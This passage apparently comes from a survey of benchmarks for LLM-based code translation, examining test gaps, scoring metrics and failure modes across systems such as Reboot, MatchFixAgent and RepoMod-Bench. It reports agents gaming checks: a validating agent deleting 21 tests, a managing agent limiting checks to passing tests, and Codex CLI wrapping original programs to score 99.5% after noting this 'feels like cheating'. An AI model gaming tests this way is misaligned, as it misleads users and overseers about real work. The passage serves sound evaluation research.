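The interfaces also differed. In a program called LTRE, the C function `nfa_get_size` returns the size of a data structure. The human annotators made it a method, `Nfa::len`, as a Rust programmer would expect, while the generated interface kept the name `nfa_get_size`. A model that fills in `Nfa::len` produces better-looking Rust, but the improvement came from the annotators. CRUST-Bench scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a model would design good Rust on its own, and later researchers had to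 measure code quality separately.

A fixed interface also rules out redesign. Under CRUST-Bench's rules, an agent that merged two C files or replaced a hand-made list with one from Rust's standard library could fail even if the program worked. The TransRepo-Bench skeletons include even private helpers such as `GetIndex`. This may be acceptable to a team that wants a faithful port, since it probably wants a familiar structure, but it is a poor test for anyone hoping that the move to a new language will also clean up the design.

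Later benchmarks avoid the problem by using hidden end-to-end tests. These work well for command-line tools, but they can only reach a library through its interface, so a library's tests have to specify at least the functions that its users call.

### RustRepoTrans: one function in a finished project

Of these benchmarks, RustRepoTrans gives the translator the most help. Ou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Repository-level Context Code Translation Benchmark Targeting Rust*, avoided porting tests by finding projects that programmers had already rewritten in Rust with Rust tests. They searched GitHub for phrases such as "Rust version" and extracted the functions from both versions of each project. A text-similarity search then picked the ten most likely originals for each Rust function, GPT-4o chose among them, and the researchers checked its choices by hand. This gave 375 tasks from C, Java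 and Python.

In each task, the model receives one function in the source language, the signature of the Rust function, and everything in the Rust project that the function depends on. One task uses `OAEP_ENCODE`, a C function from the cryptography library Apache Milagro that pads a message before encryption. The model gets the C code, the Rust signature of `oaep_encode`, two Rust helper functions that it calls, the Rust type for the random number generator, and a constant for the output length. The model writes the missing function, and the project's own tests run on the result.

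In tests with models available in September 2024, Claude 3.5 did best, translating 43.5% of functions correctly at the first attempt. It scored 74.3% on earlier benchmarks without such context, but those benchmarks also used different functions, so the scores are not directly comparable. Ou and colleagues attribute 61.9% of failures to dependency errors, such as incorrect references to functions or variables. Claude 3.5 failed more than half the time even though it was given every dependency.

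RustRepoTrans is also more prone to contamination than benchmarks that commission new translations, because every correct answer was on GitHub before the benchmark existed. Contamination could only have raised the scores, so the low results of 2024 still stand, but a high score from a newer model would be harder to interpret.

Ou and colleagues defend the small tasks as realistic because developers often migrate a project piece by piece while keeping its architecture. This is true of many migrations, but the architecture in their tasks comes from a finished Rust project, where someone had already decided how to split the code into modules, which types to use and how to build it. An agent that translates a whole codebase has to make all of those decisions itself.

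### Were whole repositories too hard?

*RustRepoTrans Repository level Context Code Translation Benchmark Targeting Rust* (2025), the team's version for the software engineering conference ASE 2025, goes further, arguing that full-repository benchmarks are so far beyond existing models that the results give no useful guidance for improving them. If every model scores close to zero, a researcher cannot tell which one is better or whether a new training method has helped.

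This was true for weaker models, and still is. Three of the twelve models in Khatry and colleagues' main comparison solved no CRUST-Bench project in any setting. *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment* (2026) describes tests of open-weight coding models with roughly 7 to 33 billion parameters. None of them solved any project without help, and the best solved five out of 100 with the researchers' own translation method. Single-function tests are more informative for comparing models of that size.

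The argument was already doubtful for the strongest models when the conference version came out in November 2025. That August, scores on CRUST-Bench ranged from 0 to 48, a spread wide enough to rank models and to see that repair helps.

By July 2026, *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) had tested newer models on 20 complex projects from CRUST-Bench, which the models translated one C file at a time. Without compiler feedback, GPT-5.3 Codex passed the tests in 35.5% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 32.0%. When the models could see the compiler's errors after each attempt and try again, both reached 61.0%. Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters went from 8.3% to 30.3%. These percentages are not comparable with the project counts above, because the tasks are smaller and the researchers chose them to be difficult. They do show that compiler errors still cause a large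 share of frontier models' failures, and that models can fix most of these errors once they see them.

RepoTransBench supports both sides, because how informative a whole-repository task is depends on the models and the language pair. Methods succeed less than 10% of the time from dynamic to static languages, so a developer learns little about those pairs. In the other direction, success rates of 45% to 63% leave plenty to compare.

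Benchmarks that use whole programs can also separate frontier models. On Vals AI's *Code Migration*, where models rewrite whole programs in another language, including COBOL programs in Java, GPT-6 Astra scored 67.7% and Claude Opus 5 scored 57.5%. The gap is wide enough to rank two of the strongest models of 2026, but the benchmark is expensive to run, at about $44 and $61 per test for the two models.

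## 2025 to 2026: errors that the supplied tests miss

A test suite can pass a wrong translation if no test uses an input on which the translation and the original program behave differently, and it can fail a correct translation if a test or the software that runs it is faulty. In 2025 and 2026, researchers re-examined published translations and found many cases of both.

*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026) found defective translations among those released by all eleven systems it covers, and 86 of these defective translations had passed the systems' own checks. Some of those checks could not have failed. One system, VERT, uses Kani, a tool that tries to prove that an assertion in a Rust program holds for every input within set bounds. VERT had recorded 90 passes from Kani, but the program never reached the assertion in any of them, so Kani had proved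 nothing about the translation.

### Reboot: full marks on the supplied tests

The clearest measurements come from *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, which describes a system called Reboot. Reboot's coding agents first simplify the C program by removing one or a few language features at a time, such as regular expressions or exceptions, and cutting the tests to match. For mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, this produces 17 working programs, the smallest of which can only print a piece of text. The agents translate the smallest program to Rust and then restore the features step by step. Each version must pass its tests before they go on to the next.

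Reboot translated six interpreters this way. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours and cost $460 to $1,780, and a person had to intervene 1 to 11 times. None of the six Rust programs has unsafe blocks, and all of them pass every supplied test.

One of the researchers also wrote a second test suite for each interpreter, which took 10 to 20 hours per program. Reboot had no access to these tests. The researcher wrote about ten tests by hand, added more with a coding agent's help, and ran them all on the original C program to confirm the expected output.

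| Interpreter | Lines of C | Coverage of the supplied tests | Supplied tests passed | Unseen tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wren | 8,325 | 88% | 851 of 851 | 134 of 146 (92%) |
| awk | 6,332 | 74% | 279 of 279 | 160 of 203 (79%) |
| gnu-bc | 7,525 | 85% | 134 of 134 | 99 of 126 (79%) |
| mujs | 17,090 | 88% | 187 of 187 | 163 of 218 (75%) |
| picoc | 8,486 | 81% | 154 of 154 | 139 of 200 (70%) |
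| pocketpy | 23,271 | 81% | 83 of 83 | 125 of 203 (62%) |

The six translations together failed 276 of the 1,096 unseen tests. These failures show that none of the six is equivalent to its original program. Code coverage was a poor predictor of the failures. The supplied tests for awk covered the least code, yet the awk translation did better on the unseen tests than the mujs and picoc translations. The failure rates depend on how hard the new tests were, so they don't show how often an ordinary user would run into a bug.

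The researchers also checked the mujs translation against Test262, the official JavaScript conformance suite. The C version passed 9,853 of its tests, and the Rust translation passed 8,268 of those, or 84%. The researchers then had the same agents translate mujs again without simplifying it first. Both translations passed all 187 supplied tests, but the second passed only 36% of the conformance tests that the C version passed.

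Agents can also interfere with the tests they are supposed to pass. During the mujs translation, a validating agent removed 21 tests, and a person had to correct it. In an attempt to translate pocketpy without simplifying it first, the managing agent told the validating agents to check only the tests that already passed.

### MatchFixAgent: a second verdict on 2,219 functions

Many translation tools check each function separately, and their verdicts can be wrong too. Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *MatchFixAgent*, re-examined 2,219 translation pairs, each consisting of an original function and its translation. The pairs came from 24 real projects in six language pairs, and all of them had already been through an earlier check:

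- AlphaTrans translates Java to Python and runs the original Java tests on the Python methods.
- Oxidizer translates Go to Rust. It records what each Go function receives and returns while the Go tests run, then tries the same inputs on the Rust function.
- Skel translates Python to JavaScript and runs JavaScript versions of the Python tests.
- RustRepoTrans, the benchmark of single functions in finished Rust projects, uses those projects' own tests.

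MatchFixAgent reaches its own verdict in three steps:

1. A language model compares the two functions in six separate analyses. These cover the order in which the code runs, the flow of data between variables, inputs and outputs, library calls, error handling, and what the function is meant to do. For the first two, a program measures how similar the functions' structures are and skips the model if the similarity is at least 0.7.
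2. A coding agent reads the six reports, then writes and runs tests in both languages. If it finds a difference, it tries to repair the translation.
3. A verdict agent weighs the reports against the test results and decides whether the functions are equivalent.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this took about five minutes and $1.22 per pair. MatchFixAgent gave a verdict on 99.2% of the pairs, compared with 71.6% for the earlier checks. The earlier checks gave none when no test ran the function or when their own software crashed. Where both gave a verdict, they agreed on 1,143 pairs (72.8%) and disagreed on 428.

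To find out which verdicts were right, two of the researchers reviewed up to five disagreements in each direction from every project. Each independently checked whether the claimed difference between the functions was real. Their rulings matched in 83.7% of cases, and they settled the rest by discussion. They removed 14 cases that they could not judge fairly, and MatchFixAgent was right in 88 of the remaining 145 (60.7%).

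| Earlier check | Pairs | Agreement with MatchFixAgent | Sampled disagreements where MatchFixAgent was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxidizer | 192 | 63.7% | 84.1% |
| AlphaTrans | 1,346 | 69.3% | 73.5% |
| Skel | 337 | 79.3% | 53.5% |
| RustRepoTrans | 344 | 80.2% | 12.5% |

The overall figure of 60.7% is a rough guide at best, because the two reviewers had helped to develop MatchFixAgent and the sampling gave a project with 20 functions nearly as much weight as one with 646. The low figure for RustRepoTrans suggests that a good set of tests written by people can still be more accurate than a model's judgement, at least for a model from early 2025.

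Of the 88 wrong verdicts from earlier checks, 42 came from inadequate tests. For example, one Go function counts the characters in a string, while its Rust translation uses `.len()`, which counts bytes. Both give the same count for plain English text, the only kind in Oxidizer's tests, so Oxidizer marked them equivalent. MatchFixAgent found the difference by testing an emoji, which is one character but four bytes. Another 27 wrong verdicts came from errors in converting values between languages, and 11 from an overly strict definition of equivalence.

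The model hallucinated in 30 of MatchFixAgent's own 57 wrong verdicts, and in 10 it missed an input that would have revealed a difference. In seven others, it found a difference on an input that could never occur in normal use. In six, its definition of equivalence was too strict. In one of these six, the C function returned a copy of a folder's path, while the Rust version returned a read-only reference to the path. This is normal in Rust, and no caller would notice the difference.

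The researchers also checked 110 pairs on which MatchFixAgent and the earlier checks agreed, and found 106 of the shared verdicts correct. In one of the four wrong verdicts, both had accepted a Rust function that returns an error if a word is missing from a table, although the Go original skips the word. In another, both had rejected a correct function because of a compile error elsewhere in the project.

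### ReCodeAgent: when the translator also ports the tests

*ReCodeAgent* presents a system in which one agent translates both the code and its tests, and another runs the tests and reports failures. The translated tests may not check the same things as the originals.

By automatic measures, the translated tests nearly always match the originals. ReCodeAgent translated 1,484 tests, and 99.3% kept the same number of assertions. The researchers could compare 1,891 expected values automatically, and all of them matched. But after two language models made a first pass, people reviewed 174 of the tests and judged only 88% accurate. Counting assertions was unlikely to reveal the faults in the rest.

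ReCodeAgent's translations passed 98.1% of the tests that it had ported itself. They passed 93.1% when the researchers ran checked versions of the same 1,484 tests that ReCodeAgent hadn't seen. Most of the checked versions came from the developers of the earlier tools, but the researchers ported Oxidizer's 229 Go tests to Rust by hand because Oxidizer doesn't translate tests. Over half of the failures came from one project, commons-csv, where some of the checked tests were themselves wrong. For example, one passed a list to a function that takes two separate strings in the Java original.

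On a larger set that also includes CRUST-Bench's tests, ReCodeAgent passed 1,822 of 2,107 tests (86.5%), and the earlier tools passed 542 (25.7%). This understates the earlier tools' performance, because about half of the tests never ran on their translations. In AlphaTrans's translation of the Commons CLI library, one class raised an error whenever a program tried to create an instance of it. Most of the test files needed that class, so only 66 of 381 tests ran, and AlphaTrans got no credit for the functions that the other tests would have checked.

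To get around this, the researchers also tested each function separately, which they could do for every project outside CRUST-Bench:

| Measure, outside CRUST-Bench | Earlier tools | ReCodeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Checked tests passed | 27.7% | 93.1% |
| Functions validated separately | 66.9% | 97.8% |

ReCodeAgent still leads, but by 31 percentage points instead of 65. Testing functions separately can also expose errors that a weak test misses. For example, a test in the Go project nameparts checks only that the function `Parse` does not crash when given "I am a Popsicle". Oxidizer's Rust version passes but gets the full name wrong.

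### Generated tests

The simplest way to strengthen a weak test suite is to generate more tests automatically. ReCodeAgent finds functions that the developers' tests never run and writes tests for them in both languages. Its 3,642 tests raised average coverage from 70.8% to 85.4%. Reviewers read 502 of them and found that 71.1% covered previously untested code.

The translations passed 99.6% of the generated tests, but this is weak evidence that they are correct. The agents repair each translation until its tests pass, so a high pass rate is expected. If a language model misinterprets the original code, it can also repeat the mistake in the tests.

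Raising test coverage is also a poor way to find differences between a program and its translation. *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of choosing new tests. In the paper's system, ACToR, one agent translates a C program into Rust and a second looks for inputs on which the two programs give different results. Each such input becomes a new test, and the first agent has to fix the translation. In the comparison system, the second agent instead adds tests that raise coverage of the C code.

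The researchers ran both systems on 57 command-line utilities such as `ls` and `cp`, then ran each system's translations on the other's tests. ACToR's translations passed 95.1% of the coverage-driven tests, while the coverage-driven translations passed 58.4% of ACToR's. Part of this gap arises because ACToR keeps only tests that have exposed a difference between a translation and the original C program, which makes its tests harder. The tests still ran successfully on the original programs, so the coverage-driven translations behaved differently from the C on more than 40% of them.

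ACToR also spent about twice as much money as the comparison system. But when the researchers gave both the same budget on six smaller programs, the comparison system's pass rate on ACToR's tests was still only 42.4%.

### Fuzzing

Differential testing can take its inputs from a fuzzer, a program that generates them in large numbers, often by altering earlier ones to reach new code. Because a fuzzer isn't limited to inputs that seem reasonable, it is good at finding cases that a programmer would overlook. But many functions rely on their callers to pass sensible values. Suppose a C function returns the nth entry of a table with 100 entries, and every caller checks n first. If a fuzzer calls the function directly with n = 5,000, the C code will read unrelated memory and the Rust code will stop with an error, so the fuzzer will report a difference that users could not encounter.

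MatchFixAgent's agent made the same mistake when it wrote tests for textrank, a Go library that ranks sentences. It found that a function and its translation return different numbers if a table starts with a particular entry, but the library's public functions can't put the table in that state.

One remedy is to fuzz the whole program from outside, so that every input is one a user could supply. ACToR does this and counts only inputs that do not cause memory errors in the C program. However, a fuzzer that sends random text to a JavaScript interpreter will mostly produce syntax errors, so the code behind the parser will hardly run.

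Fuzzers can also reject correct translations by crashing. *Towards Translating Real-World Code with LLMs* (2024) describes a fuzzer for Rust translations that passes values between the two languages by converting them to JSON, a text format. If the conversion cannot handle one of the types, the check fails even if the translation is correct. *RustAssure* (2025) reports that only 10 of 31 functions from that tool, Fluorine, passed its checks, because the fuzzer crashed on others. RustAssure compares functions by reasoning about unknown values instead of trying particular ones. It established that 25 of the 31 were equivalent to the originals, so Fluorine had failed to confirm at least 15 correct translations.

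*Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) counts a translation as a success if fuzzing finds no difference from the original program before a time limit. A success therefore depends on the length of the limit and on how many of the inputs got past the program's first checks.

### Running translated parts inside the original program

Another approach runs the original tests on the original program with one function replaced by its translation, so the tests don't need to be ported. AlphaTrans does this with GraalVM, which can run Java and Python together, so a Java test can call a Python method. Because the inputs come from real callers, they don't include the impossible ones that the fuzzer generates. A bug in one translated method also can't affect the results for another.

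This method needs extra code to pass objects between the languages, and that code has bugs of its own. Ke, Ibrahimzada and colleagues (2025), in *MockingBird*, had three people judge 700 Python translations by hand without knowing the automatic results, and then compared their judgements with GraalVM's:

| GraalVM's result | Translations | People disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 301 | 15 were wrong |
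| Failed or stopped with an error | 199 | 98 were correct |
| No test ran the code | 200 | no verdict to compare |

About 5% of the translations that passed were wrong, and about half of those that failed or stopped were correct. In one case the Python code was right, but the connecting code did not give it access to a private Java variable, so the test crashed.

Most of the errors were missed because the tests had gaps. The Java call `hasNext()` checks whether a list has another item without taking it. One translation replaced it with Python's `next()`, which takes the item, so the code that follows would skip one. The translation passed because no test checked the position in the list afterwards.

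Ke and colleagues built MockingBird to avoid running the two languages together. It records what each Java method receives, returns and changes while the Java tests run, and turns those records into Python tests. When a method calls other methods, the test supplies their recorded results, so the translations of those methods don't affect the outcome. MockingBird wrongly accepted one of the 700 translations and wrongly rejected two. The wrongly accepted translation printed its output later than the Java version, a difference the recordings do not capture.

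Ke and colleagues also estimate that MatchFixAgent is wrong on at least 8.2% of Java-to-Python functions (62 of 758). Ibrahimzada and another researcher worked on both systems, so the estimate does not come from a rival team. The count of 62 seems to assume that MatchFixAgent was wrong in 26.5% of all 233 disagreements. That rate is the MatchFixAgent paper's own figure for AlphaTrans, but reviewers had read at most 40 of the disagreements, so the estimate is less certain than it looks.

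### Flaky tests

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others, although nobody has changed the code. If it fails while an evaluator is scoring a translation, it looks exactly like a translation error. Even rare failures add up when a translation has to pass every test. If each of 200 tests fails at random once in 100 runs, a perfect translation has a probability of

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

of failing at least one of them.

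Some tests are flaky because the program depends on the time, random numbers or the order in which parallel tasks finish. Ibrahimzada and colleagues therefore left out the functions that RustRepoTrans takes from the networking project libp2p. The libp2p tests could have failed correct translations, which would have unfairly counted against RustRepoTrans in the comparison.

Automatic checks can add flakiness. MockingBird's two wrong rejections came from values that naturally vary. In one, the test required a Python object to have the same hash code (a number computed from its contents) as the Java object, although the two languages calculate it differently. Some of the Java tests that Ke and colleagues generated with a tool called EvoSuite depended on a particular operating system, language setting or time of day. AlphaTrans splits the original tests into smaller pieces, and some of these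 worked only if another piece had run first.

ACToR avoids most of these problems by accepting only single-threaded programs that behave the same way on every run, and by removing trivial differences such as file paths before it compares outputs. Its pass rates therefore don't measure the translation of servers and other programs that do several things at once, where a translation can also get the order of events wrong.

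## February 2026: hidden tests run from outside the program

Reboot's six interpreters passed every test its agents could see but failed about a quarter of the hidden tests. Hiding all the tests avoids inflated scores, and end-to-end tests are the easiest to hide because an agent can pass them without knowing any function names.

RepoMod-Bench, which Li, Ahmed and colleagues released in February 2026, uses only hidden end-to-end tests. It has 21 open-source projects in 8 languages, with 1.6 million lines of code and 11,616 tests. Its projects range from 14 to 211,000 lines and average about 76,000, compared with an average of 958 in CRUST-Bench.

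The researchers work for Modelcode, a company that sells code modernisation. Their main finding, that general-purpose coding agents fail on large codebases, suits the company's business. But they did not test a product of their own, and they published the benchmark and its code so other people can rerun it.

### One test suite for every language

A test for the JSON tool jq could look like this:

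```
echo '{"name": "Ada", "age": 36}' | jq '.age'
```

The program passes if it prints `36` and exits without an error. To test a Go translation, the evaluator runs the same line with the new program in place of `jq`. A test of a web API sends a request and compares the response with the expected one.

For each task, the researchers picked a project that people use only through the command line or a web API. They adapted its existing tests to run through that interface, checked them against the original program, and removed all tests from the source code given to the agent. The agent can split the new program into files in any way, rename everything, and replace hand-made data structures with standard ones.

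Because the tests come from the original developers, an agent that misreads the source code cannot repeat its mistake in the tests, as ReCodeAgent could. *CodeMeepo* (2026), a paper on a later migration system, cites RepoMod-Bench for hiding its tests and argues that what a success shows depends partly on where the tests came from.

A drawback of testing from outside is that the output has to match exactly. The agents' prompt includes a warning that differences in whitespace, error messages or exit codes will fail tests. A Rust programmer would normally use a library such as clap to generate the error message for an unknown option, but its wording differs from that of Python's argparse. To pass a test of that message, the agent has to copy the Python wording, even if no user would mind the change.

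### Codex CLI's 99.5%

Before the main experiment, the researchers ran two agents on an earlier version of the benchmark with ten programs. Codex CLI, OpenAI's harness, scored 99.5% but translated only three of them: two small web APIs and jmespath, a query language for JSON. For five others, it wrote a wrapper, a short program that starts the original and passes on its output. For the remaining two, it used outside libraries or copied in existing projects. Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, attempted real translations of nine programs and used an outside library for the tenth.

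In its reasoning on the jq task, Codex first noted that translating jq into Go was a big job and that matching every option seemed unrealistic. It considered running the existing jq program and wrote that this "feels like cheating". It then reasoned that users might accept a wrapper given the time constraints, and wrote a Go program that launches the C version with the same arguments.

Behavioural tests cannot catch a wrapper, so Li, Ahmed and colleagues added a rule to the prompt. Agents may not run or wrap the original program, call its code through a foreign function interface (which lets code in one language call code in another), or use a library that provides the program's core functionality. The researchers warn agents that breaking the rule will result in a score of 0%, and that a partial but genuine translation is worth more than a wrapper that passes every test.

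The researchers report that this eliminated the shortcuts. Codex averaged 50.1% in the main experiment on what appear to be the same ten projects, so about half of its earlier result probably came from programs it had not translated.

A rule in a prompt works only if the agent obeys it or somebody checks, but evaluators can also make cheating harder. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), where agents build software from a written specification, the evaluators copy the finished work into a fresh container without a network before they run the hidden tests. This would break a Go program that launches jq from the source folder, but not one that includes its own compiled copy of jq. To catch the second kind of program, somebody has to inspect the submitted code, as Hong and colleagues later did.

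### Results by project size

The main experiment used two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Each ran in its developer's own harness and in OpenCode, an open-source harness. Each of the four combinations tried every project once, for 84 runs. The average pass rate across the four was 91.3% on projects under 10,000 lines, 66.9% on projects between 10,000 and 50,000 lines, and 15.3% on larger ones.

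The table breaks this down by agent, using the paper's scores for individual projects. The first four columns of figures are mean pass rates.

| Agent | Under 10,000 lines (3 projects) | 10,000 to 50,000 (6) | Over 50,000 (12) | All 21 | Median project | Projects at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 100% | 79.1% | 19.7% | 48.2% | 29.7% | 4 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.2 | 100% | 66.9% | 16.8% | 43.0% | 23.4% | 4 |
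| OpenCode, Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 56.9% | 20.3% | 42.0% | 29.1% | 2 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 64.5% | 4.3% | 30.4% | 4.7% | 5 |

The smallest size group has only three projects, including a 14-line "hello world" web service and a 762-line task-management API. Codex scored zero on the task-management API, while the other three agents passed all its tests. That one run accounts for nearly all of the 8.7 points the group lost.

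Li, Ahmed and colleagues also compare the harnesses. GPT-5.2 scored 12.6 points higher in OpenCode than in Codex CLI, and Opus 4.5 scored 6.2 points higher in Claude Code than in OpenCode. The researchers conclude that the design of the agent matters at least as much as the model. This is weak evidence, because a single project going from 0% to 100% moves the average across 21 projects by 4.8 points. Codex's failure on the task-management API accounts for more than a third of the 12.6 points, and one bug in OpenCode's translation of a program called tokei accounts for about 4 of the 6.2. The researchers did not repeat the runs, so we can't tell how often such failures happen.

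### Averaging over projects or over tests

Claude Code's 48.2% is a mean over projects. If project i has n_i tests and the translation passes a share p_i of them, the researchers calculate

(p₁ + p₂ + … + p₂₁) / 21

The alternative is to count every test once:

(n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + … + n₂₁p₂₁) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n₂₁)

With the paper's own test counts and pass rates, this gives about 27%, or roughly 3,100 of the 11,616 tests. The gap between the two averages has a simple form:

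mean over tests − mean over projects = Cov(n, p) / n̄

Here n̄ is the average number of tests per project, about 553, and Cov(n, p) is the covariance between a project's number of tests and its pass rate. The gap is negative, so Claude Code tended to have lower pass rates on projects with more tests.

Neither average suits every purpose. The mean over projects gives the 14-line web service the same weight as qalculate, a calculator with 211,000 lines. Without the three smallest projects, Claude Code's mean falls to 39.5%. The mean over tests depends on how many tests the original developers wrote, which may have little to do with how much work a translation takes. On the median project, Claude Code passed 29.7% of the tests, so the 48.2% figure doesn't mean that it gets about half of a typical program working.

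The ranking also depends on the measure. Codex comes last on both the mean and the median, but it has the most perfect translations, with five. That is only one more than Claude Code, too small a difference to mean much, but an organisation that wants a drop-in replacement would care more about the number of perfect translations than about the average.

Counting only perfect translations hides near misses, as it did in RepoTransBench. *Zero2Repo* also uses all-or-nothing scoring. Its strongest agent solved 15 of 17 projects, and the agent's code for each of the other two passed at least 96% of the tests. But a pass rate can overstate how much of the software works, as Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *NL2Repo-Pro*, a benchmark in which agents build libraries with a median of 74,000 lines.

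### How the translations failed

Li, Ahmed and colleagues sorted the failures into four kinds.

A single bug can make a translation fail almost every test. OpenCode with Opus 4.5 translated Tokei, which counts the lines of code in a project, into 3,241 lines of Go, but the translation's line counts were off by one. Nearly every test checks those counts, so it scored 3.6%. A Python translation of a program called charcoal-cli scored 0.5% because one invalid f-string (Python's syntax for inserting values into text) stopped the program from loading. Starting the program once under the evaluator's version of Python would have exposed the error. OpenCode with GPT-5.2 translated charcoal-cli without this mistake and scored 99.5%.

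A low pass rate can therefore come from a nearly finished program or from one the agent barely started. The researchers' second preliminary experiment distinguishes these cases. They ran Claude Code five times in a row on each of ten projects, with each session continuing from the previous one's files. The average pass rate rose from 66.6% to 77.6%. Tokei accounts for four-fifths of that gain, having risen from 7.6% to 96.4%. The other nine projects gained 2.4 percentage points on average.

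The agents had four hours for each project, but each stopped after 16 to 39 minutes on average. On large projects, they often stopped with most of the program missing. Codex wrote 1,059 lines to replace Hugo, a website generator with 122,000 lines, and 773 lines to replace uncrustify, a code formatter with 162,000. For the accounting program ledger, OpenCode with Opus 4.5 wrote 4,773 lines that handled basic accounting but lacked most of the reports. Taskwarrior, a to-do list manager, has at least 52 commands, and the agents typically wrote 10 to 12 of them.

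Since the tests are hidden, an agent has to decide for itself when it is done, and agents are poor at this. Factory's *Legacy-Bench* tests agents on old code in languages such as COBOL and Java 7. In 97% of failures, the agent believed it had solved the task. Factory sells coding agents and built the benchmark itself, but its explanation is plausible. Java errors produce messages an agent can act on, while a COBOL program with a wrong number format compiles, runs and prints output that looks correct. Similarly, a missing command in Taskwarrior causes no error until somebody tries to use it.

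Some tasks require replacing a library that has no exact equivalent in the target language. Gitleaks, which searches code for leaked passwords using regular expressions (text patterns), must be translated from Go to Rust. Go's pattern engine accepts some syntax that Rust's usual library does not, so some patterns fail silently or match the wrong text. The two GPT-5.2 agents scored 5.7% and 2.9%. The researchers call such cases genuine translation barriers, but the two Opus 4.5 agents scored 91.4% and 94.3%, so this barrier was not hard to get around. Hugo is a better example of a barrier. Its users write page templates in a Go format that no ready-made engine in the target language fully supports, and the best translation scored 46%. An agent could write the missing engine, but that is a large project.

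RepoMod-Bench gives each project one target language, so its results cannot separate the difficulty of a program from the difficulty of a language pair. Vals AI's Code Migration benchmark allows that comparison by having agents translate each of 30 command-line programs into four languages. Across 79 models, the average pass rate ranged only from 21.9% for Rust to 23.1% for Java, but individual models varied more. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, scored 76.6% with Java as the target and 55.6% with Rust.

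Li, Ahmed and colleagues describe Qalculate, prettier and jq as a hard ceiling for agents that cannot acquire specialist knowledge as they work. Qalculate can do symbolic mathematics, such as rearranging an equation, but no agent produced much more than a basic arithmetic calculator, and the best scored 19.5%. For the code formatter prettier, Codex submitted a program that returns its input unchanged, which scored 0%. Claude Code's version of jq handled common filters but failed on advanced ones, scoring 47.9%.

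This explanation is odd for a translation task, because the agent has the complete source code, including the algorithms for symbolic mathematics. An agent that replaces them with a basic calculator has skipped the hard part, which looks much like early stopping.

### The claim of a scaling collapse

The researchers call the fall from 91.3% to 15.3% a scaling collapse and say that source code size is the strongest predictor of difficulty. The agents clearly did much worse on the large projects, but it is less clear how the drop depends on size.

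What the agents could do hardly dropped from the small projects to the medium ones. On each of the six medium projects, at least one agent scored 94% or more. The average for these projects is 66.9% because some runs scored almost nothing. Of the 24 runs, 16 scored above 80% and seven scored below 6%. No run on any of the 21 projects scored between 52% and 81%. This pattern fits single fatal bugs and unlucky choices better than a gradual loss of ability as programs grow.

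The agents did worse on the large projects. Even if we take the best of the four agents' scores on each one, the average is only 26.7% and the highest is 51.5%. The largest medium project, gitleaks, has 22,400 lines, and the smallest large project, ledger, has about 50,000. Because the benchmark has no projects between those sizes, it cannot show whether performance drops suddenly or gradually as projects grow.

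Among the twelve large projects, size is only weakly related to score. The agents averaged 7.6% on ledger and 9.8% on Taskwarrior, which has 55,300 lines, but 25.7% on Hugo and 26.9% on jq, which are more than twice as big. The rank correlation between size and average score is about −0.24, where −1 would mean that every larger project scored lower. Above 50,000 lines, what a program does seems to matter more than its length.

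Li, Ahmed and colleagues argue that the difficulty lies in keeping a coherent understanding of the architecture across thousands of files, since agents can now open files as needed instead of fitting the whole program into memory. That may be true, but it is hard to test because the agents stopped early, using on average between 7% and 16% of their available time. An agent that writes 1,059 lines to replace 122,000 has not yet had to keep track of a large architecture.

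More sessions alone did not fix this. After five sessions, Claude Code's score on Taskwarrior had risen only from 19.9% to 21.1%. Each session started afresh on the existing files, though, and an agent that finds a working to-do list program may conclude that little is left to translate. *CodeMeepo* is designed to address this problem by comparing the translation with the source and turning each gap into a new task.

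The prompt may also have contributed. After the preliminary run, it told agents that a partial translation was more valuable than a wrapper, which an agent could take as permission to stop early. Between the earlier experiment and the main one, Claude Code's single-session score fell from 19.9% to 9.2% on Taskwarrior and from 58.8% to 47.9% on jq. Each score comes from one run and the set-up changed in other ways, so the drops could easily be due to chance or to those other changes.

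The results show that agents from late 2025, working alone for one session, did not finish translating large programs. They are weaker evidence that the agents could not have done so with better supervision.

### Translations that already exist

Two task names, `jq-gojq` and `httpie-xh`, include the name of an existing translation. Gojq is the public Go version of jq, and xh is a Rust version of HTTPie, a Python tool for sending web requests. With the network open, an agent could have downloaded either one from the registries that supply ordinary Go and Rust packages, and only the rule in the prompt prohibited it.

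The scores give little sign that agents copied gojq, since a copy should have passed most of the tests and the best result on jq was 50.9%. HTTPie is harder to judge because Claude Code scored 96.0%, while OpenCode with the same model scored 44.5% and both GPT-5.2 agents scored zero. Claude Code may have written a good translation, or it may have remembered parts of xh from training, which would leave no trace in the network logs. This kind of contamination could also distort scores in *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026), which has models rebuild programs without their source code.

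Later benchmarks stop agents from downloading existing solutions. *Zero2Repo* makes code-hosting sites unreachable and blocks installation of the original package. Qi, Liu and colleagues give the agent no network access at all. A further risk for RepoMod-Bench is that models trained after its publication in February 2026 may have seen the benchmark itself.

### Newer models

There seem to be no published results for newer models on RepoMod-Bench, so it is unclear whether they would still score 15% on its large projects. The nearest evidence comes from Vals AI's Code Migration benchmark, which has a similar design without some of its weaknesses. The agent has no network access, and the evaluator builds the agent's program and runs 100 to 400 hidden command-line tests on it. A separate checker gives zero to any submission that wraps the original program, hardcodes expected outputs or is still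 in the source language. A second part of the benchmark has ten COBOL programs to translate into Java.

On the 30 command-line programs, GPT-5.4 scored 23.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 35.2%. Both are somewhat newer than the models in RepoMod-Bench. By the end of October 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 67.5% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had reached 69.8%. Vals AI does not break the scores down by project size, so it is unclear from them whether large programs are still disproportionately hard. But scores have risen so quickly that it would be unwise to treat the 2025 results as the limit of what models can do.

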